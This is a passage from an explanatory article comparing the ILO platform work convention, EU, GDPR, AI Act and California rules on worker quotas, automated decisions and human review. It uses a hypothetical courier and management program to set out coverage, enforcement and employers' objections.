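Neither law sets a maximum pace. An employer could require 400 items an hour as long as workers got the breaks the laws protect and the pace broke no safety rule.

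In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed. It said it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their colleagues. The commissioner considered this the kind of system the law was meant to address. If Amazon's argument succeeded, an employer could avoid the law by replacing "250 items an hour" with "don't be among the slowest". That rule may be harder on workers because they can't tell when they have done enough.

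### A global convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Under Articles 13 to 15, which cover automated systems, countries that ratify the treaty must require platforms to tell workers, before they start, about systems that monitor them or generate decisions about their work. Workers must be able to get a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their access to work. They must also be able to ask for a review, "as appropriate", when an automated decision withholds their pay, closes their account or ends their engagement.

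The convention requires "appropriate human involvement" in this process but lets each country define the phrase. Unlike the European directive, it does not reserve dismissal decisions for people. Bot Populi criticises the convention for not requiring platforms to disclose their systems' objectives, the categories of data they use or people's role in decisions.

Article 5 requires that platform workers have the right to leave a situation that they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious threat to their life or health, without suffering undue consequences. The right applies even if they aren't employees or turn out to be wrong about the danger. Ana, for example, could refuse to drive into floodwater if she had good reason to think it was deep.

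The ILO's convention on platform work binds only countries that ratify it. It takes effect 12 months after the second ratification, so it cannot be in force before June 2027. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) reports that the American and New Zealand governments voted against it, while those of Britain and India abstained.

### Who is covered, and what a reviewer can do

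| Law | Who has the protection | Can the reviewer reverse a decision? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms, with fewer rights for the self-employed | Yes, overseers must have authority to override | National law, due 2 December 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone, employed or not | Not stated, but the person can contest the decision | 2018 |
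| AI Act | Anyone whose work a high-risk system manages | Yes, the design must allow it and overseers need authority | 2 December 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Employees | The reviewer can block use of the output | 1 July 2027 |
| Warehouse quota laws | Employees at large warehouse employers | No review required | 2022 and 2023 |
| ILO convention | Platform workers, unless a country excludes a category | Left to each country | After two ratifications |

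Very different rules can therefore apply to the same program. If C directed couriers for a European app, a person would have to make every decision to suspend one of them. If it directed staff in an ordinary European warehouse, the directive would probably not apply, and the staff would have to rely on the GDPR and, later, the AI Act. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* objects to tying human review to platform work when the risks also arise in other work. This seems right, since an unfair automated penalty is no easier for warehouse staff to contest than for couriers.

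In California, by contrast, the final version of SB 947 protects employees. Earlier drafts also covered "deactivation", the usual term for closing a gig worker's account. The final version still uses the word in one clause on the burden of proof, but ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that legislators removed the protections for gig workers.

The European directive's rules on data, information and human decisions cover self-employed people, but its ban on undue pressure does not. Some self-employed people also have no right to a review under Article 11, which excludes "business users", who sell services to consumers through a platform and have separate rights under a 2019 regulation. A self-employed courier could therefore have a right to know how C sets her deadlines, but no right under the directive to safe deadlines.

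The directive presumes that a worker is an employee where the facts indicate direction and control, so that platforms can't avoid these duties by calling everyone self-employed. The platform then has to prove otherwise. The use of automated systems to organise the work is one of the facts to consider, so the more tightly C directs Ana, the stronger her claim to be an employee. The ILO convention contains no such presumption, according to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* (2026). It requires countries to classify workers mainly by how they work and are paid.

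### What enforcement has shown

Most of these rules are too new to have an enforcement record. In the older cases, regulators and courts have been most successful at enforcing duties that are easy to check, such as providing a written notice, explaining a decision or deleting data. They have had less success regulating how hard people work. The French and Californian penalties mainly concerned records and paperwork, though both cases began with concern about the pace of warehouse work.

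Small penalties may also fail to deter. Under SB 947, the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper review takes a manager two hours, at a cost of $120. An employer that considered only this penalty would save money by skipping the review unless the chance of being caught was above

120/500 = 24%

The calculation leaves out punitive damages and legal fees, which the act allows in a civil action. But only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors have an express power to bring one, so a dismissed worker may have to persuade an official to take the case. European fines can be much larger. The maximum for breaching Articles 7 to 11 of the directive is the same as under the GDPR, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

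### Employers' objections

Newsom objected to the 2025 bill because it would have imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as ITPro quotes him. This objection is fair for software that only arranges a rota, but weaker where a program's judgements can lead to dismissal, because a worker who learns how it judges them only after a penalty has had no chance to comply. SB 947 met the objection by requiring notice only after a decision. A better compromise might have kept advance notice for systems that rate or discipline people. SB 947's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, argues that human oversight is necessary because such systems are prone to errors, bias and misjudgements.

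Companies also complain of uncertainty. Lawyers who advise employers warn in Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* that it is unclear which businesses count as platforms, and that the presumption of employment could lead to many claims. The concern about which businesses are covered is reasonable, especially while most countries have no final law. As for the claims, a company can rebut the presumption, and a claim succeeds only if the worker really is an employee. Spain had already introduced a similar presumption in 2021, and Belgium in 2023.

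Another objection is that explanations reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. Uber made the trade secrets argument in Amsterdam, but the appeal court thought the harm an unexplained dismissal does to workers outweighed Uber's interest in secrecy. The ILO convention requires countries to protect commercially sensitive information, while the European directive lets courts order a platform to disclose confidential evidence and take steps to protect it. Employers seem to have a stronger case for keeping fraud checks secret, because a full description could show a dishonest driver how to avoid detection. Even then, the company can tell a driver what it thinks they did.

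Waiting for a person to decide can also be slow, which would be dangerous if Ana were falling asleep at the wheel at 3 a.m. But if C takes her off the road for safety and the platform keeps paying her, this is probably not a decision "of equivalent detriment" that a person has to make. A platform that sends people out at 3 a.m. should in any case have someone on duty to handle such cases.
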